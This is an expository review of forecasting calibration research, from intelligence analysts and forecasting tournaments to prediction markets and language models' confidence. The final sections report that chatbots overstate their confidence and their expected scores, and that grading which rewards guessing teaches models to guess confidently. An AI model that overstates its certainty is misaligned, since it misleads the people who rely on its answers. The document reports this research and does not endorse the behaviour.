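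The errors were larger for statements officials thought likely than for those they thought unlikely. To find out why, Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should total 100% at most. Over 280 questions of this kind, they totaled 110%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false, or they may tend to agree with whatever they are asked about.

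This tendency could explain nearly all of the difference. An excess of ten points over two answers is five points each. Subtracting five points from both probabilities changes the officials' 90% to 85% and their 10% to 5%. The first is then 28 points too high and the second 27 points too low, so the overconfidence is about the same at both ends.

The officials were also overconfident when they answered in words, so the use of numbers was not the cause. Friedman had some of them use the terms recommended to American intelligence analysts, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

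Friedman also tested a very short training. Before the survey, he showed a randomly chosen group of officials how overconfident earlier participants had been and told them that almost everyone would have scored better with less extreme answers. They spent an average of two minutes reading this. Their answers were on average 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 for the other officials, and their Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291.

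The improvement came almost entirely from greater caution. It was real and took little effort, but the trained officials still did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. We also don't know whether the effect lasted, because each official took only one survey. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees stayed cautious for months but were still no better at telling easy questions from hard ones.

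### Reviewed reports and quick answers

Both sets of people worked in national security, but the two studies measured different things, so both results can be true. An analyst who specialised in the region wrote each Canadian forecast, usually after consulting other experts, and then had to defend it to a manager who could change it. Friedman's officials answered dozens of questions on many subjects at one sitting, alone and without looking anything up. Friedman describes their answers as first intuitions, but argues that these still matter because officials often have to act quickly and because first impressions influence later ones.

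Review by managers and colleagues doesn't always remove overconfidence. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in American national intelligence estimates, which are heavily reviewed. The early judgements were quite overconfident, and later ones were better. Stastny and Lehner studied 99 forecasts by American analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

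The choice of questions may explain as much as the review does. An analyst decides what to forecast and how to word it, and can leave out anything she has no idea about, while Friedman's officials had to answer whatever he asked. He chose questions for their relevance instead of drawing them at random, so he may have included too many with surprising answers, as critics said of the laboratory quizzes. He found overconfidence in nearly every subset of his questions, but that doesn't rule out a bias in how he chose the whole set.

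Easy questions also limit how overconfident a forecaster can be. The Canadian analysts were on the right side of 50% for 94% of their forecasts, so claiming certainty every time would have made them overconfident by only six percentage points. The officials could have been overconfident by much more. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the Canadians were more underconfident on their harder forecasts.

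Researchers could test this directly by asking analysts for a private probability before they consult anyone, then comparing it with the one in the final report. If the private probabilities were as overconfident as the officials' answers, the review process would explain the caution in the final reports. If they were already cautious, the explanation would have to be something about the analysts or their questions.

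Until someone runs that test, an agency should not use another agency's correction. Mandel and Barnes gave the same warning about their own correction, which turns 90% into 100%. That change suited the Canadian forecasts, but Friedman's officials were right only 57% of the time when they said 90%, so it would worsen the Brier score of those answers from 0.35 to 0.43.

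## Forecasting tournaments, public platforms and markets, 2011 to 2026

Friedman's security officials had to rely on their first intuitions. From 2011 to 2015, American intelligence agencies ran a much longer test on volunteers, who could research each question for weeks and revise their forecasts as often as they liked. The National Academy of Sciences had just published a report calling for systematic records of how accurate analysts' probabilities were. The agencies' research arm, IARPA, responded with a tournament in which five university teams recruited their own forecasters and competed to give the best probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, whose researchers included Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won so clearly that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after two years.

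### Questions and daily scores

IARPA wrote the questions itself. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) lists its criteria. A question had to matter to American policy and have an outcome that nobody could dispute, and it usually had to settle within a year. IARPA tried to avoid events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. It released four or five questions a week, and they stayed open for 114 days on average. One was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011.

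Forecasters had to divide 100% among all possible outcomes. This ruled out one of the errors in Friedman's survey, where the officials' probabilities for two opposing statements added up to 110%.

A forecast stood until the forecaster changed it or the question settled, and the project averaged the forecaster's daily Brier scores on the question. Suppose a forecaster says 60% for 50 days, 90% for the next 40 and 99% for the last ten, and the event happens. Her score is 0.084. Counting only her first forecast would give 0.16, and counting only her last would give 0.0001. Anyone reading a forecasting record therefore needs to know which method produced the scores.

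Daily scoring also penalises people who forget to update. One question was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone between September and the end of December 2011. Such events had happened in about 20% of four-month periods. If they are equally likely on any day, someone who starts at 20% should lower the forecast to 11% by November and 4% by 11 December. On that day a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The project's trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone, although lowering the forecast week by week was sensible.

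### Training, teams and superforecasters

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned its forecasters to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates where they could, and to watch for overconfidence. Team members exchanged articles and criticism on a website, but each made their own forecast.

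Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report average Brier scores for the first two years. They used Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, so the second-year figures below are half of theirs:

| | Forecasts in a question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
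| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, training alone improved the score by 8%, working in a team by 18%, and the two together by 28%. Both training and teamwork improved calibration and resolution. Both still helped after Mellers and her colleagues adjusted for how early people forecast and how often they updated, so the gains did not come simply from waiting for more news.

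The superforecasters were the top 2% of forecasters in the first year. The project put the best five people from each of its 12 experimental groups, 60 in all, into five elite teams. If luck had brought them to the top, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, report that their scores did not fall back in either of two years, over hundreds of questions on many topics.

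This is strong evidence that some people forecast world politics better than others, which sceptics had doubted, but weaker evidence about why. The superforecasters revised their forecasts more often, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. They also had better teammates and a flattering title. All 60 were moved into elite teams, so nobody knows how well they would have done without the move.

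Much of superforecasters' advantage lay in resolution, the ability to tell events that would happen from events that would not. According to Hindustan Times, they could do this 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest ten points made their Brier scores significantly worse, so even their small distinctions carried information. An agency that makes its analysts choose among seven verbal categories may therefore be losing some of what its best analysts know.

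Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, looked for traits that predicted accuracy among 743 participants. The better forecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness, and spent longer on each question. Of their working habits, how often they updated their forecasts best predicted accuracy. These are correlations, and a person who enjoys forecasting may both update more and read more.

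### Half a million forecasts

Moore and colleagues made the most detailed study of calibration in the tournament. They analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years, excluding the superforecasters. Most participants were well-educated men in their thirties, and many spent several hours a week forecasting for a payment of $150 to $250 a year that did not depend on accuracy.

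Each person's confidence was measured as the probability they gave to the outcome they thought most likely. Confidence averaged 65.4%, and 63.3% of the favoured outcomes happened, so overconfidence was 2.1 points (the paper's abstract says 3%). Researchers had typically found overconfidence of about nine points on selected quiz questions, and Tetlock's political experts had averaged 12. The calibration curve lay close to the diagonal over most of its length.

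When people gave 95% they were right 90% of the time, but when they gave 100% they were right only 84% of the time. Claims of certainty made up 7.8% of forecasts. If every forecast counts equally, their 16-point gap adds about 1.2 points to average overconfidence, more than half of the total. Most of this excess came from claims made early in the time a question was open. Mellers and colleagues had found the same pattern in the first two years, when forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time if people made them in the first fifth of a question's open period and about 90% of the time if they made them in the last fifth.

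The Brier score does little to deter forecasters from claiming certainty. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always says 100% and is right 84% of the time averages 0.16, where lower is better. Saying 84% each time would have averaged 0.134. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who is certain and wrong.

Training and teamwork had different effects on confidence:

| | Average confidence | Hit rate | Overconfidence |
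|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training mostly made people less confident, as it had with Friedman's officials and with Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees. Working in teams mostly helped people to be right more often. The effect of an hour's training lasted the whole year, although forecasters also saw their scores throughout, which may have reinforced the training.

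Practice made little difference to calibration. It improved somewhat during a tournament year, but forecasters in their third year had about the same calibration curve as those in their first. In the opening month, forecasters were 59.0% confident and 57.0% correct, so they were already well calibrated before many questions had resolved. In the last month of the third year, they were 76.4% confident and 76.1% correct, but the questions were different. Confidence and accuracy rose together as a question's deadline approached, but a small gap between them remained.

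This counts against the idea that people need years of feedback to become calibrated. It doesn't show that feedback is useless, because everyone in the tournament received it and knew from the start that they would be scored. Moore and colleagues admit that their data give few clues about why even the untrained people working alone did so well. One possible reason is that the volunteers, unlike Friedman's officials, could skip questions. The average forecaster answered 65 of the 344 questions. Anyone who skipped a question received the median score of the others in the group, so forecasters had a reason to skip questions they knew nothing about.

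However, forecasters' ratings of their own expertise on a question had little relation to how accurate or well calibrated they were.

Moore and colleagues compare their forecasters with meteorologists, who are known for good calibration, partly because the two groups had similar Brier scores. The forecasters scored 0.14 in the last week of each question, and the meteorologists scored 0.13 for next-day rain. The calibration curves are better evidence for the comparison than the scores, because a forecaster in the last week of a question can often score well just by noticing that nothing has happened yet.

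### Why averages are too timid

The project's official entries combined many individual forecasts. Averaging removes much of the noise in people's judgements, but it also tends to produce probabilities too close to 50%, even if each person is slightly overconfident.

Suppose three people each start by giving an event an even chance. Each then finds a different piece of evidence that justifies raising the probability to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average is 70%, just as it would be if they had all found the same piece of evidence. But someone who had all three people's evidence, and knew the pieces were independent, would multiply the odds to get (7/3)³, which is almost 13 to 1, or 93%.

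Noise adds to the problem near the ends of the scale, where it pulls the average towards the middle.

Forecasters call the remedy extremising, which means pushing the average towards 0 or 1. The project took a geometric average of the forecasters' odds and raised it to a power a. For n people with odds o₁ to oₙ,

combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(a/n)

With the three people above, a = 1 leaves the forecast at 70%, a = 2 gives 84% and a = 3 gives 93%. This is the correction that Mandel and Barnes used on the Canadian analysts, applied to a group instead of a person. If a group's members are badly overconfident and all know the same things, the best value of a can be less than 1, which moves the average towards 50%.

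The right power, *a*, depends on how much of the forecasters' information overlaps, so researchers can't work it out from the forecasts alone. If three people have read the same article and each says 70%, the combined forecast should stay at 70%. Researchers fit *a* to questions that have already settled and hope that new questions resemble them.

Extremising by the wrong amount can make forecasts less accurate. With a = 2, an average forecast of 90% becomes 98.8%. This improves the expected Brier score only if events with an average forecast of 90% happen more than about 94% of the time. If they happen 90% of the time, the average was already calibrated and extremising makes it worse.

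Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's formula beat a simple average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%. This gain was not due to extremising alone, because the formula also gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people who had good records or put in more effort. In a later review of research on finding skilled forecasters, Atanasov (2023) reports that forecasters' skill may matter more than how their forecasts are combined.

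### Reading the records of platforms and markets

Public platforms collect forecasts from anyone who chooses to take part. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities and earn points. On a prediction market such as Kalshi, they trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents is often read as a 30% chance.

The choice of when to measure a forecast matters as much here as in the tournament. In the Metaculus Cup, a contest that lasts about four months, entrants earn the most points by being closest to the truth for longest, so early forecasts count. A market has a new price with every trade, and a researcher has to choose between the closing price, the price a week earlier and an average. Closing prices make a market look better at forecasting than it is, since many outcomes are nearly known by then. Counting every trade gives the most weight to the busiest questions, and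 counting every day gives the most weight to those that run longest.

Easy contracts can also inflate a market's calibration record. A contest with 20 candidates produces 20 contracts, and at least 19 of them must pay nothing. If most of those trade at about a cent, the low end of the calibration curve will look good regardless of how accurate the prices are for the two candidates who might win.

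Accuracy figures from these sites depend heavily on the subject. The Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares two such figures, neither of which measures calibration. Sports prediction markets in a 2010 study did 0.04 Brier points better than guessing 50% every time. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, answering mostly geopolitical questions, did 0.13 points better. Sports leagues try hard to keep matches even, while some political events are obviously very unlikely, so the difference doesn't show that the professionals are three times as skilled.

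Economists recently reported that buyers on Kalshi overpay for long shots, which are contracts on unlikely events. This error is easy to miss on a calibration curve. If contracts priced at 5 cents pay out 3% of the time, the curve is only two percentage points below the diagonal there, but buyers lose 40% of their money. Telling 3% from 5% reliably takes about 800 independent contracts, and contracts on the same election or the same day's weather are not independent.

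Traders who spot an overpriced long shot have little reason to bet against it. Someone who bets against a 5-cent long shot puts up 95 cents to win 5. If the true chance is 3%, her expected profit is 2 cents, or about 2%, before fees. If her money is tied up for a year, she might do better with a savings account. Likely events can be underpriced for the same reason. If she could earn 4% interest elsewhere and the exchange pays none, a contract that is sure to pay $1 in a year is worth only 96 cents today. A price therefore reflects both traders' beliefs and the cost of acting on them, so someone who wants a probability should recalibrate the price using past contracts with similar prices and similar lengths of time left to run.

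### Experts and superforecasters on threats to humanity

The intelligence tournament's forecasts covered periods from a few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best test so far of whether superforecasters keep their advantage on technical subjects and over longer periods. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another.

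The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 questions that had settled by the middle of 2025. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be luck. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's.

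As in Tetlock's earlier study, individuals failed to beat very simple rules, such as predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the rule that current trends would continue.

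The worst surprises were about AI. The table gives the average probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

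The superforecasters' four misses were related, because all four outcomes depended largely on how fast language models improved. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. In the extreme case, where a single unexpected burst of progress produces all of them, the chance of all four equals that of the least likely one, 2.3% or about 1 in 43, and the results are closer to one bad miss than to four.

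The experts' advantage over the superforecasters shrinks in the same way. If the outcomes were independent, the set was about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If the outcomes all had one cause, it was less than four times as likely. This is a reason to give the experts' views on AI somewhat more weight, but not to conclude that experts forecast better in general. The other questions did not suggest that they do.

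Because the errors on the four questions share a cause, they are weaker evidence of miscalibration, but they are no less serious. Someone who relied on these forecasts to plan for AI would have been wrong on all four questions at once. Averaging across the questions, or across forecasters who had all underestimated the same trend, would not have helped.

The participants underestimated progress on the AI questions but overestimated it for two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. On both questions, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. A rule fitted to the AI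 questions, such as "expect faster change than forecasters do", would have made these climate forecasts worse.

### Forecasts over many years

Many of the questions that governments care about concern the next ten or fifty years, and there is little evidence on how well calibrated forecasters are over such periods. Moore and colleagues cite Tetlock's finding that experts forecasting long-term outcomes in their own fields were overconfident by more than 20 points, compared with about three points for people forecasting short-term outcomes outside their fields. Economists also become more overconfident when they forecast more than a year ahead. Neither result covers superforecasters, who were selected using questions that mostly settled within months.

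In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled short-term questions had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw to humanity by 2100. The most accurate people were spread among optimists and pessimists, so researchers could not use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term views to trust. The tournament's first report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), documents large disagreements between superforecasters and experts that months of debate barely reduced.

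The lack of a correlation might mean that short-term skill is unrelated to judging the distant future, or that 38 questions, several of them driven by the same causes, measured short-term skill too roughly to show a link. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for a new kind of tournament, acknowledges that forecasters still lack reliable ways to weigh conflicting long-term claims. It recommends scoring short-term questions strictly while experimenting with other methods for long-term ones.

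Time is the main obstacle to checking the calibration of long-range forecasts. Someone who makes ten-year forecasts sees results from perhaps four separate decades in a career, and all her forecasts for any one decade depend on the same wars, recessions and inventions. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to check, because nobody would be alive to score them if extinction happened.

The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. It includes questions on global temperature, the number of major public health emergencies and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that last event a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The answers will give a first indication of how accurate these forecasters are over eight years, but they will cover only one such period.

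## Language models' confidence in their own answers, 2017 to 2026

Like psychologists' tests of students, most tests of calibration in language models use questions with known answers, because researchers can check the responses at once. Forecasts for 2030 will take years to check. Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways that often give different results, a problem that did not arise with students.

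### Word probabilities, stated numbers and repeated answers

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can measure the model's confidence by looking up the probability it gave to "B" when it wrote that answer. She can instead ask the model for a percentage, which it generates like any other text. Or she can ask the question in 20 separate conversations and count how often the model gives the same answer, so 14 answers of "B" would count as 70% confidence. Counting works only if the model picks tokens partly at random, because a model that always picks the most likely token will mostly repeat the same answer.

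When a model answers with a single letter and no reasoning, a letter with a word probability of 70% should come up in about 70% of repeated runs. Many models now write out their reasoning first, and the word probability can then differ from the share of runs that give that letter. Suppose the reasoning leads to "B" in 14 of 20 runs and to "C" in the other six, and always ends with a sentence naming the answer. The final letter only repeats that sentence, so its probability is close to 100% in every run, even though "B" came up in only 70% of them. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they compared word probabilities with stated confidence.

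Word probabilities also depend on phrasing. A model may split its probability between "Canberra" and "the capital is Canberra", so each gets a low probability even though they are the same answer. Asking the question repeatedly and grouping the answers by meaning avoids this problem but measures only consistency, and a model that has learned a common mistake from its training text can repeat it 20 times out of 20.

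A model's stated confidence can indicate very little about whether its answer is right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports a test on 2,487 American medical exam questions. All the models typically stated more than 80% confidence, whether they were right or wrong, and they used multiples of five. Median stated confidence was 90% for Llama 3.1 70B and 100% for GPT-3.5. Word probabilities were also high, with medians from 93% to 100%, but they exceeded 80% significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

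Michael and colleagues, however, found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than word probabilities in GPT-4o and two Llama models. The two results are compatible because the medical study showed that word probabilities had better resolution, which does not imply better calibration.

### Temperature scaling and the effects of post-training

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that as neural networks, the technology behind language models, made fewer mistakes, their calibration got worse. A simple correction called temperature scaling was often the most effective remedy.

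A network gives each possible answer a score z and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T first:

probability of answer j = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σ exp(zᵢ/T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and researchers choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score on questions with known answers. When a question has two possible answers, the formula raises the odds to the power 1/T. If T is 2, a probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). Mandel and Barnes used the same formula on Canadian intelligence forecasts. Their best power was 2.2, or a T of about 0.45, which made the forecasts more extreme because the analysts had been underconfident.

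Changing the temperature T doesn't change which answer the model rates most likely, so temperature scaling changes a model's confidence without changing its accuracy. But if a model is overconfident about law and underconfident about science, any T that helps with one subject hurts with the other. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) addresses this problem by extending the method to data from several domains.

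Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* whether three early language models were well calibrated on factual questions, and their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) were more positive in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed a model one of its own answers and measured the probability it gave to that answer being correct. They also trained an extra component to estimate, from the question alone, whether the model knew the answer. To check that estimate, they sampled many answers to the question and counted how many were right. If 12 out of 20 were right, the estimate should have been 60%.

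OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. A plausible reason is that the two stages reward different things. In the first, developers train the model to predict the next word using the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the model does best when its probabilities match how often each word follows. Post-training instead rewards answers that people like or that a grader marks as right, which shifts probability towards those answers whether or not the shift matches the odds of being right.

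Later work supports OpenAI's finding. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes post-training as reducing false statements but worsening calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues found that rewarding models only for right answers also worsens calibration. But the medical study suggests that some information about correctness remains, because its chatbots' word probabilities still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones.

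### People and chatbots on the same questions

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks and asked both to estimate their scores before and after each task. In early 2025 they used two quizzes with two possible answers per question. One had 22 questions on popular culture that were hard to look up. The other had 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as which sports team had higher grades, with answers that were not online. About 110 people took each quiz, and each chatbot took it 100 times.

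| | Right answers | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Popular culture (22 questions)** | | | |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| **University (30 questions)** | | | |
| People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
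| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Most of the chatbots overestimated their scores, but the size of the error varied too much for that generalization to describe any one of them well. On the university quiz, ChatGPT's predicted score was more than six answers too high, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was off by about one answer or less.

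The change between estimates made before and after a task is more consistent. Doing a task never made people's calibration significantly worse, but it usually did for ChatGPT and Gemini. The clearest case was an earlier test with 20 sketches to identify, where Gemini 1.5 Flash on average predicted 10.0 correct answers, got 0.9, and then estimated that it had got 14.4. Cash and colleagues suggest that people notice how hard a task feels and that chatbots have no such experience to draw on. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an exception, since its estimates improved on both quizzes.

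Cash and colleagues conclude that chatbots were slightly better calibrated than people overall, with smaller errors in 13 of 24 comparisons and larger ones in seven. However, their measure favours the chatbots. It averages the gaps between predicted and actual scores, ignoring direction. On the popular-culture quiz, people's average prediction was only 0.4 questions below their average score, but their average gap was 3.5. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted 1.6 too many on average, but its average gap was only 2.5. Claude counts as better calibrated partly because 100 runs of one program resemble each other more than 110 people do. Luck also adds to the gaps, since people who guessed every answer and sensibly predicted a score of 11 would still be off by about 1.9 on average.

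Neither people nor chatbots were good at telling which of their answers to the popular-culture quiz were right. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, people had given the right one higher confidence 50% of the time, no better than chance, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the chatbots, had done so 65% of the time. With the sketches, the figure was 79% for people and 76% for ChatGPT. The task seems to matter more here than whether a person or a chatbot is doing it.

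Chatbots also tended to be overconfident on the same questions as one another. On the popular-culture quiz, the question-by-question correlation in overconfidence was between 0.41 and 0.83 for all but one pair of chatbots, and close to zero between chatbots and people. Averaging the answers of several chatbots will therefore remove less error than averaging those of the same number of independent forecasters.

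*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* reports that both models and experts were right more often when they were more confident, and calls both calibrated on that basis. The study did not test whether probabilities matched hit rates. The researchers measured a model's confidence by the difference in perplexity (how unexpected a text is to the model) between two abstracts. That difference is not a probability, so it can show whether accuracy rises with confidence (resolution), but not whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

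### The hard-easy effect in models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were right. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance exam, where they got 59% right, and most models were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. This looks like the hard-easy effect, but Juslin and colleagues had shown that luck and the limits of the scale can produce much of that effect in people.

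One of the six sets, LifeEval, avoids part of the problem. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within one, five, ten or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the true probability from American government life tables instead of counting right answers, so a lucky or unlucky run could not make a question look easier or harder than it was.

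The effect was still there. When guesses had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. But the average hides a large difference between ordinary chat models and reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering:

| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
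|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 3.7 points | 15.0 points |
| Extra overconfidence for each 10-point rise in difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Confidence stated as a multiple of 5% | 61% | 91% |

If a model's confidence never changed, its overconfidence would rise by ten points for every ten-point rise in difficulty. Claude 3 Haiku's rose by 9.96 points, so it gave almost the same confidence, about 80%, to easy and hard questions. Random error near the ends of the scale can't explain this.

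These figures imply that the reasoning models' confidence changed about 83% as much as their chance of being right, and the chat models' about 27% as much. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 500-question test, the figure for untrained people was 37%. The comparison is rough, because it is easy to tell how hard a LifeEval question is. A guess within 20 years is clearly more likely to be right than a guess within one. The models may also have seen the life tables in training.

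Michael and colleagues think models are more likely to have seen the answers to the science questions, so training data could distort the results on the other sets even more. A model that has memorised an answer gets it right, but its stated confidence may not rise to match, which could explain some of the underconfidence on easy questions.

### Ranges from models

Like people, models make much larger errors when they have to give a range. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used questions from a student science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as powers of ten. Across several small commercial models, ranges that should have contained the true answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time.

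For GPT-4o-mini, they also built ranges from the probabilities that the model gave to each possible power of ten:

| Intended share inside | Ranges the model stated | Ranges from word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The stated ranges contained the answer about as often when the researchers asked for 90% confidence as when they asked for 99%. Alpert and Raiffa's Harvard students had shown much the same pattern. The ranges calculated from word probabilities were much better, so those probabilities contained information about the model's uncertainty that its stated ranges did not include. Epstein and colleagues could not repeat this with the other companies' models because those companies did not release enough of the word probabilities.

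One proposed explanation is that a model considers only part of the range of possible answers each time. If that part holds 65% of the probability, ranges meant to contain the right answer 90%, 95% and 99% of the time will contain it about 59%, 62% and 64% of the time. These figures are close to the observed ones, but almost any theory with one adjustable number could fit three figures that vary so little.

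Conformal prediction can correct the ranges without explaining them. Researchers take a few hundred questions with known answers and measure how far each answer falls outside the model's range. If widening every range by a factor of 1,000 at each end would make 99% of them contain the answer, they widen all future ranges by that much. The corrected ranges will contain about 99% of new answers, provided the new questions are like the old ones, but ranges widened this much may be too wide to be much use.

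Newer models are still overconfident. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that no model's 95% ranges contained the true value more than 44% of the time, and that most models' ranges had to be two to five times as wide to reach 95%. The Harvard students' ranges had been too narrow by a similar factor. More reasoning did not consistently help, although reasoning models had done well on LifeEval. The difference may arise because LifeEval supplies the width of the range and asks only for a probability. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards found that people also did better when they only had to give probabilities.

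*QuantSightBench* (2026) tested how well models forecast numbers with the help of searches. The best three were Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose 90% ranges contained 79.1% of outcomes, Grok 4 (76.4%) and GPT-5.4 (75.3%). Newer models beat older ones from the same company, which is better evidence of progress than a comparison with other tests.

Most of the failures seem to come from overprecision rather than bad estimates. *CausalDS* (2026) had 12 models analyse data and give 95% ranges for the size of an effect. In 72% of the misses, the model's best estimate and the middle of its range were both within 25% of the true value, but the range was too narrow to include it.

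### How grading and rewards shape confidence

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that grading teaches language models to guess, just as exams that give no marks for a blank answer teach students to guess. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 20% chance of being right still earns 0.2 points on average. They prove that "I don't know" can never be the best response under such grading. It can be the best response if the penalty for a wrong answer is large enough. With a penalty of one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

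Developers compete on tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight of the most widely cited, including GPQA and SWE-bench. Some tests use a language model as the grader, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these graders sometimes accept long, incorrect answers.

The argument explains why a model guesses, but not why it calls the guess 90% likely. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't score the stated probability, so a model could guess and honestly say 20% without losing points. The exaggerated confidence must therefore have another cause. Michael and colleagues suggest that people may prefer confident answers, in which case training on their ratings would reward high stated confidence.

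Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the stated number counts. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty for the confidence q that the model states:

- right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- wrong answer: −q²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which gives p². This rises with p, so the model still gains by finding better answers. An answer that is 50% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.25 if the model states 50%, compared with zero for deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0%.

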